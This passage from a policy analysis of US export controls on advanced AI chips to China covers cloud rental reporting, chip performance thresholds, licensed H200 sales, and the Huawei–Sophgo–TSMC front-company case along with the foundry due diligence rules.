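Providers would need to report only the customer's ultimate parent, who pays, the number and type of chips, their location and the hours used. The government doesn't need the customer's code or data to measure how much computing power is rented this way. Providers could report chips used for recommender systems separately, which would help resolve the uncertainty about TikTok without anyone having to inspect its videos.

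Resellers need the same duty as the chips' owner, or they could report themselves as the customer. The 2024 proposal would have made American cloud companies ensure that their foreign resellers identified customers too. Both versions of the Remote Access Security Act cover whoever provides the access, so BIS could penalize a reseller directly. Penalizing a reseller is easier in Virginia, where US officials can subpoena its records, than in Singapore.

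### Is it better to watch than to block?

The main security argument for leaving the route open is that US agencies can observe Chinese developers who use American data centers. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. This information could include what Chinese developers are training and how well it works, which would be hard to learn if they trained on a cluster in Inner Mongolia.

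However, Chinese companies know this too, which Tan suggests is the likely reason they prefer data centers in third countries. The small American share fits that explanation, given that American cloud companies and their large rivals hold about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents by King's count, though some of these are abroad. If Chinese developers take their most sensitive work elsewhere, US agencies mostly see the work those developers don't mind showing. Recent Nvidia chips can also keep data encrypted while processing it, which limits what the cloud company can see.

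Supporters of open access also argue that Washington can end a rental quickly in a crisis but can't recover a smuggled server. Ending a rental does stop future computing, but it doesn't take back a model the customer has already trained, because the customer can download the weights and keep them after the account closes. Rentals for running a model are therefore safer to allow than rentals for training one, since a customer who only runs a model loses the benefit when access ends.

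Opinion on whether such controls are practical has also changed. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) recommended against controlling cloud access for all Chinese entities, because doing so didn't appear feasible and might do harm. It proposed alternatives, including controls on particular dangerous actors and uses. But BIS now applies a broad control of this kind to foreign data centers, which are harder for it to supervise than American ones. If BIS can make that control work abroad, infeasibility is a weak reason to exempt data centers in the United States.

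The intelligence argument would justify leaving this route open only if agencies could show that the value of what they learn from it outweighs the computing power it gives renters. Outsiders can't judge that from public evidence, but congressional committees can ask agencies for their evidence in a classified session. Customer reports would also make surveillance easier by showing agencies which accounts to watch.

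### Has demand moved to the United States?

Tan argued in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. ByteDance is well placed to rent there because it already has American suppliers and, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), rents almost all its data center capacity even in China.

The first market evidence mostly shows Asian data centers looking for American buyers, not Chinese buyers moving to American data centers. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg interview with the head of Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing power. He said that Asian data centers with capacity meant for Chinese companies are trying to sell it to American customers.

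In the company's index, the rental price of a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. If all the Chinese customers had moved from Asia to the United States right away, they would have taken up as much capacity as they released, and the average price should have stayed about the same. The fall suggests that some of them have stopped renting for now. But it is a small change in one company's index, and part of it may have come before the rule.

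Stan reports that a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market. Renting eight B300s at $7.19 an hour each costs about $504,000 a year, so the price of that server would pay for nearly seven years of renting. Some buyers evidently can't or don't want to rent in the United States, perhaps because they fear surveillance or can't send their data abroad. For them, smuggled chips may be the more likely substitute. But $3.4 million is the top of the market, and typical buyers may pay much less.

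It is too early to conclude that Chinese demand won't move to American data centers, because many Chinese customers of foreign data centers don't have to leave before the licensing deadline of February 17, 2027. The Center's figures imply that about 400,000 Blackwells are rented outside the United States. If the foreign rule ends half of those rentals and customers replace a quarter of the lost capacity in American data centers, ByteDance and others would rent 110,000 chips there instead of 60,000. The rule would then reduce China's access by 150,000 chips instead of 200,000.

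BIS can test this without waiting for Congress, because the Defense Production Act lets it require companies to answer industry surveys. It could ask the largest American cloud companies how many advanced chips they were renting to customers with Chinese parent companies on November 1, 2026, and ask again after the February deadline. Without the first figure, BIS won't be able to distinguish new demand from existing rentals.

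## Setting performance limits and conditions for licensed sales

Chinese companies can buy some AI chips legally, so they don't need to smuggle or rent them. Chips below the limits in entry 3A090 generally need no license, and since January 2026 BIS has approved many sales of a more powerful class that includes the H200. How much computing power reaches China this way depends on where BIS sets the limits and which conditions it attaches to licenses.

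### Chips designed to fit under a limit

Developing a new chip takes years, but a manufacturer can slow down an existing one fairly quickly by switching off some of its circuits or links. Nvidia has done this after each change in the rules.

| Chip | Limit it had to stay under | Its own figure |
|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | Link speed of 600 gigabytes per second | 400 |
| H800 (2023) | Link speed of 600 gigabytes per second | 400 |
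| H20 (2024) | TPP of 2,400 and density of 3.2 | 2,368 and 2.9 |
| RTX 4090 D gaming card (2024) | TPP of 4,800 | about 4,700 |

The A800 kept the A100's TPP of 4,992, which was only 4% above the processing threshold of the time. The H800 was a bigger problem for BIS because it kept the H100's TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. Only its links were slower, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. This kept it outside the 2022 rule, which covered only chips that reached both the processing and link-speed limits.

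Slower links hinder training, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. Its engineers reported setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or 15%, to handle communication. That loss was tolerable for a company that couldn't buy H100s.

Both chips came under control in 2023, when BIS replaced link speed with performance density. Nvidia then built the H20 from the same silicon as the H100, with most of the arithmetic units disabled. Its TPP is 1.3% below the threshold. The new limits didn't cover memory or links, so Nvidia gave the H20 full-speed links and more memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) than the H100, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350.

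### Why the best measure depends on the task

Memory bandwidth matters most when a chip is generating text. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and for every token the chip must read all the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes, so for a single user:

Most tokens per second = memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ 70

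This gives 48 tokens per second for the H100, 57 for the H20, 69 for the H200 and 114 for the B200. Each token also requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. The H20 can perform 296 trillion operations per second, enough for about 2,100 tokens, so with one user its arithmetic units are idle 97% of the time.

Operators therefore serve many users together, reading the weights once for the whole group. The H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed at about 37 users (2,114 ÷ 57) and the H200 at about 206. The H20 compares somewhat better when conversations are long, because a chip must also read each user's stored context from memory.

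In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic speed and links between chips matter more than memory bandwidth. This makes the H20 a poor training chip.

| Measure | H20 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | about 22 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
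| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 180 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |

The H20 has 7% of the B200's arithmetic performance but half its memory bandwidth. Measured by memory bandwidth, China's H20s are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many as when measured by arithmetic performance.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a license, as did any chip matching its memory or link speed. That summer Nvidia applied to resume sales. The chairman of the House select committee on China objected, saying the H20 "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. The H20 is more likely to have helped them run models than train them, but BIS wants to limit both.

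### How many permitted chips equal a banned cluster

Suppose a Chinese company wants the equivalent of 10,000 B200s, which BIS does not approve for China. Those chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 360 million. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the company would need about 22,700 H200s to match them. Dividing the B200s' combined memory bandwidth by that of one H200 gives the number needed to match their bandwidth.

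| Measure | Total for 10,000 B200s | H200s needed | H20s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 360 million | 22,700 | 152,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 80 million | 16,700 | 20,000 |

Limiting the company to H200s makes its cluster more expensive but doesn't prevent the company from building it. At the servers' rated power, 22,700 H200s need 29 megawatts before cooling, compared with 18 for the B200s. In practice, the company would need somewhat more than 22,700 H200s, because a larger cluster loses more time to communication.

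Limiting a buyer to H20s would seriously hinder training, because the buyer would have to link 152,000 chips. Generating text would take only twice as many H20s as B200s, at least when serving small groups of users. A limit on arithmetic speed alone can therefore restrict one use much more than another.

### Gaming cards and other products outside the limits

Graphics cards for gaming can also run AI models, but the chip entry exempts those with a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, at about 5,300, is over that limit, so Nvidia made the 4090 D for China. In the next generation, the RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, and the Chinese version, the 5090 D, has 4,750.

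The 5090 D has twice the H20's TPP, and its performance density is about 6.3. A data center chip with those figures would fall in the stricter tier. But the rules classify the card by how the manufacturer designs and markets it, and a buyer can still install thousands of these cards in a data center.

Large clusters of gaming cards are impractical for training. Matching 10,000 B200s would take about 76,000 cards, and each card exchanges data at no more than 128 gigabytes per second, a fourteenth of the B200's rate. Gaming cards are more useful for small models and university research.

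Lowering the limit for gaming cards would affect millions of players but stop only a modest amount of AI work. It would be better to target large orders, because a player buys one card and a data center buys thousands. BIS could require distributors to report bulk sales.

The chip entry also leaves out the switches and cables that join chips into a cluster, which matter more when each chip is weaker. Memory sold separately has its own limits.

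### The January 2026 conditions

Under its January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must meet both limits, so a manufacturer can't get around them by reducing only one specification, as it could in 2022.

BIS seems to have based these limits on existing products. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

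The exporter must also meet a set of conditions, which differ in how well BIS can check them.

| Condition | What BIS receives | How easily BIS can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip has the stated performance | Results from an independent US laboratory, which picks a sample from each batch | Easily |
| China gets no more than half the computing power sold to US customers in the same product | The exporter's sales figures | Easily |
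| Exports don't delay US orders or take factory capacity from them | A certification with supply data | Partly |
| No military, weapons or Entity List user has the chips or remote access to them | A certification and the buyer's customer-checking procedures | With difficulty |
| The exporter names intended remote users from China and seven other countries | A list based on the buyer's information | With difficulty |
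| Weights trained on rented chips go only to disclosed users, unless BIS agrees | A commitment obtained through the exporter | Hardly at all |
| The site is physically secure | A description | Only by visiting |

The condition on US sales does the most to stop manufacturers from designing chips to fit the performance limit. It caps a chip's sales to China at half its US sales, so a chip sold only in China would not qualify. To send China 100,000 slowed-down B200s, Nvidia would first have to sell 200,000 of the same slowed-down chips to Americans, who can buy the full-speed version. According to BIS's summary, the policy also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States.

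But the cap applies to each product separately and rises as American sales accumulate. It keeps China behind the United States in the quantity of a given chip without setting a fixed limit on total computing power.

The US testing requirement also raises revenue. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so the requirement means they must enter the United States before going to China. A proclamation signed the day before the policy took effect put a 25% duty on such chips. Baker McKenzie connects the two measures to President Trump's December 2025 announcement that he would allow H200 sales in exchange for a quarter of the sales revenue. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that he called the payment a tariff.

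The easier review doesn't extend to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS would consider an H200 order from Tencent for Shenzhen on its merits, but would presumptively refuse the same order for a Tencent subsidiary in Osaka. This makes little sense for security, because US officials could inspect the chips much more easily in Osaka.

### What BIS approved and what reached China

On November 19, 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Brian Mast used a power in the export control statute to publish normally confidential license information. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026.

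If all of these were H200s, they would equal 879,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025, but most never arrived. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August.

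Nvidia's revenue suggests that deliveries then picked up. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) puts the company's sales of these chips to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter it reported in November. At $33,500 a chip, an eighth of the price of a server of that generation, that would buy about 72,000 chips. Grunewald estimates 40,000, which is plausible if Nvidia charged more to cover the duty or if the $2.4 billion includes other equipment. Either way, only 5% to 8% of the approved chips reached China.

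Chinese import restrictions were one reason. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China reviews each import and makes companies keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, those chips must stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them. One company's allowance of 75,000 H200s would need about 96 megawatts, not counting cooling.

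The other was Nvidia, whose interim chief executive announced on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping the chips. She didn't say why or for how long, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). BIS licenses generally last four years, so the remaining 800,000 or so chips could still go to China if Nvidia resumes sales, Beijing lets them in, and BIS doesn't revoke the approvals.

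Press reports have described a US limit of 75,000 chips per customer, though James gives up to 100,000. The approvals listed in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) fit the lower figure only in part:

| Company | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

Tencent's total is exactly twice the 75,000 limit, so the limit may apply to each license or each manufacturer. If it does, it only weakly restricts how much one customer can buy.

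All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this "calls into question" whether Commerce had conducted a serious security review. The approvals don't necessarily break the January conditions, because the Pentagon's list is separate from BIS's lists of military users. But the conditions depend on those buyers' own accounts of who will use the chips. Commerce defends its approach by citing the policy's extra security requirements. The committee also says that Nvidia asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts to help make its sales. That allegation deserves more attention than the totals, because conditions on a sale don't work if the intermediary can't be trusted.

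### Choosing a limit

BIS has used fixed limits, but it could tie them to other chips, cap the total sold, or decide on each new product.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed performance limit | Exporters can apply it themselves | Manufacturers design chips just under it |
| Limit tied to China's best chip | Exports don't improve the best chip China can get | Ignores quantity; depends on Huawei's published figures |
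| Limit tied to the best US chip | Needs no information from China | Rises even if the danger doesn't fall |
| Quota on total computing power | Slower chips don't get around it | Someone has to count and divide it |
| Review of each new chip | Stops designs that meet the letter of a rule | Slow and unpredictable for manufacturers |

Huawei's 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, based on a commonly cited 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A limit at that level would exclude the H200. Even American chips that only matched the 910C would add to China's computing power, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. This weakens an argument that supporters of such a limit can make, that refusing to sell chips no better than Huawei's only protects Huawei from competition.

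A limit set at half the TPP of the best American chip would now be 18,000, which would allow sales of the H200. When a chip twice as fast as the B200 goes on sale, the limit would rise to 36,000, the B200's TPP. The chips sold to China would never exceed half the TPP of the best American chip, but China could make up for that by buying more of them.

A quota addresses quantity directly, and BIS can derive it from the activity it wants to prevent. Suppose no customer should be able to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than a year using licensed chips. On the earlier assumption that chips achieve 40% of their 16-bit speed:

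TPP allowed = 10²⁶ × 16 ÷ (10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 127 million

A quota of 127 million TPP would allow about 8,000 H200s. With 75,000 in one cluster, a customer could finish the run in 39 days. Even with the 10,000 that Tencent and ByteDance each received, it would take only 292 days. For the quota to be effective, BIS would have to count chips by ultimate parent company and subtract those a customer already has. It would also need a second quota for memory bandwidth, since 127 million TPP would allow about 54,000 H20s.

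The 2025 letter on the H20 shows that reviewing individual chips can stop sales of a product that the published limits allow. But Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with those limits, and it took a $4.5 billion charge on its inventory and orders after the letter. BIS could avoid such losses by ruling on a design before production starts.

Congress may also want to review sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) describes Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which would require notice to Congress of any sale to an adversary of chips at least as capable as the H20, much as with arms sales. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that his committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, with a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. AIAIAI.FYI reported that the House had added the act to its annual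 defense bill. Congressional review suits a few very large sales, but not the 100 or so extra applications a year that BIS expected under its January policy.

The best combination for licensed sales is probably a performance limit that covers both arithmetic and memory, the January condition on American sales, and a quota for each parent company. The limit and the sales condition would keep manufacturers from designing around the rule, and the quota would stop customers from compensating for weaker chips by buying more of them.

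## Chips ordered from foundries through front companies

Limits on Nvidia's sales matter less to a Chinese company that can have its own chips made abroad. Huawei designs AI processors, but the most advanced factories belong to foundries, which make chips that other companies design. The largest foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. Huawei is on the Entity List, and TSMC says it has filled no Huawei orders since September 2020, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Huawei*. A company in Huawei's position can get around the restriction by giving its design to another company, which orders the chips in its own name.

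The foundry may never see the finished product, because it makes the dies and a packaging company then puts them into a casing, often with memory and other dies. If the customer chooses its own packager, the foundry has to rely on the customer's description of the finished product.

### The Huawei, Sophgo and TSMC case

Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed them to TSMC, according to TechSpot's summary of Reuters reporting. Sophgo has ties to Bitmain, a cryptocurrency company. Clarke notes in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo was not on a US restricted list when it placed the order. Checking its name would therefore not have flagged it. Sophgo says it has never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

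A private company discovered the scheme. In the autumn of 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that takes chips apart, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found a TSMC die that matched Sophgo's order. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and told the US and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*

The consequences for the three companies were very different:

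- **Sophgo** went on the US blacklist in January 2025, according to Verdict.
- **TSMC** came under investigation by the Commerce Department. In April 2025 two people told Reuters that it might have to pay $1 billion or more, in a report carried by The Japan Times (2025). BIS had imposed no such fine by February 2026, when BIS (2026) called a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials its second-highest penalty ever.
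- **Huawei** kept the dies. It was already on the Entity List, so there was little more that BIS could do to it.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted by MEXC, estimated that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. The maximum civil penalty would be twice that value, or about $1 billion.

### How much computing power the dies could provide

Government officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei has all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Reuters reported nearly 3 million, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*. Patel's figure is 2.9 million.

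Huawei's newer 910C processor combines two such dies, so each die provides about 6,240 TPP, or 0.39 of an H100:

- 2 million dies × 0.39 ≈ 790,000 H100-equivalents
- 2.9 million dies × 0.39 ≈ 1.14 million H100-equivalents

Even the lower figure exceeds Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all chips smuggled into China through 2025, so one customer of one foundry may have supplied more computing power than all smugglers combined. Both figures are upper limits, because packaging ruins some dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce in China. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese-designed chips, including those made in China, total only 904,000 H100-equivalents, so Huawei probably had not turned all the dies into working processors.

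The stockpile matters less over time. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, to depend much more on the Chinese foundry SMIC. Huawei has also shrunk the dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, probably because too many of the large ones were defective. Huawei would therefore still benefit from access to foreign foundries, which also have more advanced processes than SMIC.

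### Why BIS chose a presumption

Since 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the finished product would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, so foundries had to find out what the customer would build. BIS concluded that customers could misstate a chip's performance and that foundries often couldn't check. Some contracts bar the foundry from analyzing the design file, and even with the file it is hard to work out how fast a chip will be. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limits for AI chips.

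The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 requires foundries and packagers to presume that a logic chip is a 3A090.a chip meant for data centers if it is made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with transistors that aren't flat. This presumption prevents a customer from escaping the control by calling the chip a gaming processor.

The foundry or packager can overcome the presumption in these ways:

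| Basis | Who qualifies | Limit on transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | Companies BIS has vetted; the first list had 33, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek | None |
| Authorized designer | Designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, with no parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, that agree to reporting | None |
| Packaging by the foundry | A foundry that packages the chip itself outside those countries and vouches for the count | 30 billion |
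| Packaging by an approved company | One of 24 packagers on the first list, which vouches for the count | 30 billion |

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS defines the count by a formula that needs no access to the design:

Approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimeter for the process × die area

TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, so a 665-square-millimeter die counts as about 60 billion, twice the limit of 30 billion. The largest die that would pass is 333 square millimeters. If a customer cut the design in half and had an approved packager join the halves, the total would again be about 60 billion, because the packager counts the transistors on all the dies in the package.

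Foundries must also send BIS a quarterly report on the AI chips they make for authorized designers, listing the products and quantities and including a customer vetting form. Questions on the form cover whether there is reason to doubt that the designer is a legitimate business, whether any party is on a US screening list, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" to any question is a red flag.

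Authorized status was meant to be temporary. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cutoff from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that, a designer keeps the status only if it has applied for approval, and the status lasts 180 days from the application. A designer that applies on December 31 will therefore have it until June 29, 2027.

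### What changed in November 2026

Under the November 2026 rule, a designer loses both packaging routes if it or its ultimate parent is in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a South Korean trade press report (이, 2026). Its chips can then overcome the presumption only if the designer is approved or authorized.

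The stated purpose of the change is to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to pass the transistor test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. BIS still trusts approved packagers, including Malaysia's KESM and Brazil's HT Micron, to count transistors, but it now wants to examine the designer too.

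The amendment will mostly affect small designers, which lack approved status and have therefore relied on the packaging routes. None of the 33 companies on the first approved list is based in the five countries. Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus* that Malaysian designers and Singapore's Quest Global have joined a program around Rapidus's 2-nanometer process. The presumption covers every logic chip made with that process, however harmless its use. South Korean foundries and packagers could lose business too. Six Korean companies, including Samsung, are on the approved packager list.

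The ownership test also has to account for Chinese technology companies that set up in Singapore and manufacture in Malaysia. *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) describes a growing number of them. Most may have ordinary commercial reasons, but a foundry can't tell which ones do from a Singapore address.

If 이's description is right, the amendment also affects far more than front companies. Previously, a designer in China could have a foreign foundry make a small phone or car chip without a license if an approved packager vouched for the chip. That designer can't become approved or authorized, so it would now need a license. Morrison Foerster says only that the affected routes depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS should clarify how it will treat license applications for such chips, since refusing them all would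 be a much broader policy than preventing another Sophgo.

### One order, step by step

Heron, a hypothetical chip designer in Singapore, secretly works for a Shenzhen company on the Entity List. Heron orders 7-nanometer dies of 300 square millimeters from a foundry in Taiwan, says they are for network switches, and hires an approved packager to package each die separately. It wants the finished chips sent to Singapore.

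| Step | Question | Answer for Heron | Could a lie get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the presumption cover this process? | Yes | No; the foundry runs the process |
| 2 | Is Heron an approved designer? | No | No; BIS publishes the list |
| 3 | Is it an authorized designer? | No; Singapore doesn't qualify | Yes, about a hidden owner |
| 4 | Does the November 2026 amendment remove the packaging routes? | Yes, because Heron is in Singapore | Yes, if only a hidden owner is in a covered country |
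| 5 | If not, is the transistor count below 30 billion? | Yes, about 27 billion | Not easily; the packager can measure the dies |

Under the original rule, Heron's order would have skipped step 4 and passed at step 5, and nobody would have needed to establish whether the chips were really for switches. If each chip matched the performance per square millimeter of Huawei's dies, it would have a TPP of about 2,800 and a performance density of 9.4. That would put it in the stricter tier of AI chips, which starts at a TPP of 1,600 for dense chips. The transistor limit therefore lets through some chips that exceed the performance limits, and Heron's customer could still connect many of them on circuit boards.

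The order now stops at step 4. The foundry needs a license to ship the chips to Singapore, and BIS can ask who wrote the design and who is paying for it. Heron could lie to BIS as well, but it would need a convincing history, engineers and customers.

Heron would do better to register in Japan and hide its Chinese parent. It could then pass as an authorized designer and order dies of any size. It wouldn't have to lie about their performance, because a Japanese company without a Chinese parent can receive AI chips without a license. The foundry's vetting form might expose the parent, but the quarterly report to BIS could come too late. The report on chips shipped at the beginning of February isn't due until May 31.

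The 180-day length of provisional status is a related weakness. Huawei obtained about 3 million dies in 2024, according to estimates cited by 3DTested. At that rate, a front company could collect almost 1.5 million before its status expired. BIS could limit how many dies an applicant may order before approval, which would let start-ups make prototypes while preventing front companies from stockpiling dies.

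A front company can also use an approved designer as an intermediary. Broadcom and Marvell, both on the list, design custom chips for other companies. If Heron hired such a firm, the foundry could rely on that firm's status, and the firm, rather than the foundry, would have to find out who Heron was. BIS could require approved designers to tell the foundry whose chip they are ordering.

A front company might also choose a country where AI chips need no license but local designers can't be authorized. The presumption that a chip is an AI chip changes how the foundry classifies it, but it only stops a shipment if another rule requires a license for chips in that class. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license worldwide, so the presumption would have mattered in such a country too. BIS removed that requirement in November 2026, so a foundry can now send a presumed AI chip there without a license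 unless the buyer or use is prohibited.

### What the presumption costs, and what could be changed

The presumption makes it risky for a foundry to know little about its customer, because without evidence it has to seek a license or, where none is required, at least treat the chip as an AI chip. This works fairly well for foundries because there are few of them and they already know the process and the die area. It would work less well for server resellers, which are numerous and get most of their evidence from the buyer.

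The drawback is that many harmless chips start out classified as AI chips. BIS expected 375 more license applications a year from the January 2025 rule. It also expected 1,704 more reports and requests, taking 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That time estimate seems far too low for a process that includes investigating a customer.

In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. A chip with 10 billion transistors and the same performance per transistor as Huawei's dies would have a TPP of about 1,040, below the 1,600 limit. A more efficient design could exceed the limit. The H100 has 80 billion transistors by Nvidia's count, and a chip with an eighth as many and the same performance per transistor would have a TPP of 1,979. SIA's fallback proposal is safer because it would exempt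 these small chips only if they also lack HBM and equivalent features, such as connections between dies.

Prototypes are another good candidate for an exemption. Designers often share a wafer to try out their chips, and each gets a few hundred dies. SIA suggested exempting up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. Even 600 of Huawei's dies would provide only about 240 H100-equivalents. But a customer could take part in many runs, so BIS should also set an annual limit. SIA also asked for an exemption for test chips that foundries make to check their own processes. That exemption carries little risk if the chips return to the foundry.

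One objection is that a foundry needs the packager's statement before it can send the packager the dies, but the packager can't examine a product it hasn't received. BIS could accept a provisional statement based on the planned package and require the packager to confirm the count before releasing the finished chips.

SIA also wanted BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only make the chip easier to manufacture. This request is harder to grant because the formula counts silicon area regardless of what is on it. To subtract the dummies, someone would have to inspect the layout, which BIS was trying to avoid.

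The association asked BIS to extend a US company's approval to its wholly owned subsidiaries wherever they are, and this request has become more urgent since November. Otherwise, an American company's design office in Singapore could lose the packaging routes even though its parent is on the approved list. BIS could fix this by letting an approved parent name the subsidiaries it takes responsibility for. Foundries would then also know exactly whose orders they can accept.

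## Memory and chipmaking equipment under uneven allied rules

A Chinese chip designer that can't use a foreign foundry can turn to one in China. If Chinese factories could make enough good AI chips, stopping smugglers and front companies would do little to limit China's computing power. Controls on finished chips therefore depend on controls over what factories need to make them.

Suppose a small Chinese factory processes 5,000 silicon wafers a month, and each wafer holds about 80 dies of the size that TSMC made for Huawei. If 40% of the dies work, the factory makes 1.9 million good dies a year. That is about 750,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 for smuggled chips.

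Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its two dies, so 1.9 million dies would need about 7.7 million stacks a year. A shortage of either limits the number of finished processors.

### What a chip factory in China has to import

HBM consists of memory dies stacked on top of each other and connected by vertical wires. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of the world's supply.

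To make the processor dies, a factory needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on the wafer. The Dutch company ASML dominates this market. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

Smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K is a constant that depends on the process. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometers. Immersion DUV machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength.

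| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | Aperture | Smallest feature if K = 0.35 (nm) | If K = 0.25 (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 | 0.93 | 73 | 52 |
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 50 | 36 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 14 | 10 |

The choice of K affects which machines are controlled. The international control list that the United States shares with its allies covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometers or less, but it calculates feature size with a K of 0.35, which leaves out immersion DUV machines. In 2023 BIS lowered K to 0.25 in its own list, which brought the more accurate immersion machines under control.

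Chinese factories have no EUV machines, so they make 7-nanometer chips by exposing the same layer several times with immersion DUV machines, which is slower and ruins more dies than using EUV. They also import machines that etch, coat and inspect wafers, and they rely on foreign suppliers for parts and repairs.

### The December 2024 controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) put HBM under license for China and the other arms-embargoed countries. The test is memory bandwidth density:

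Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the package in square millimeters

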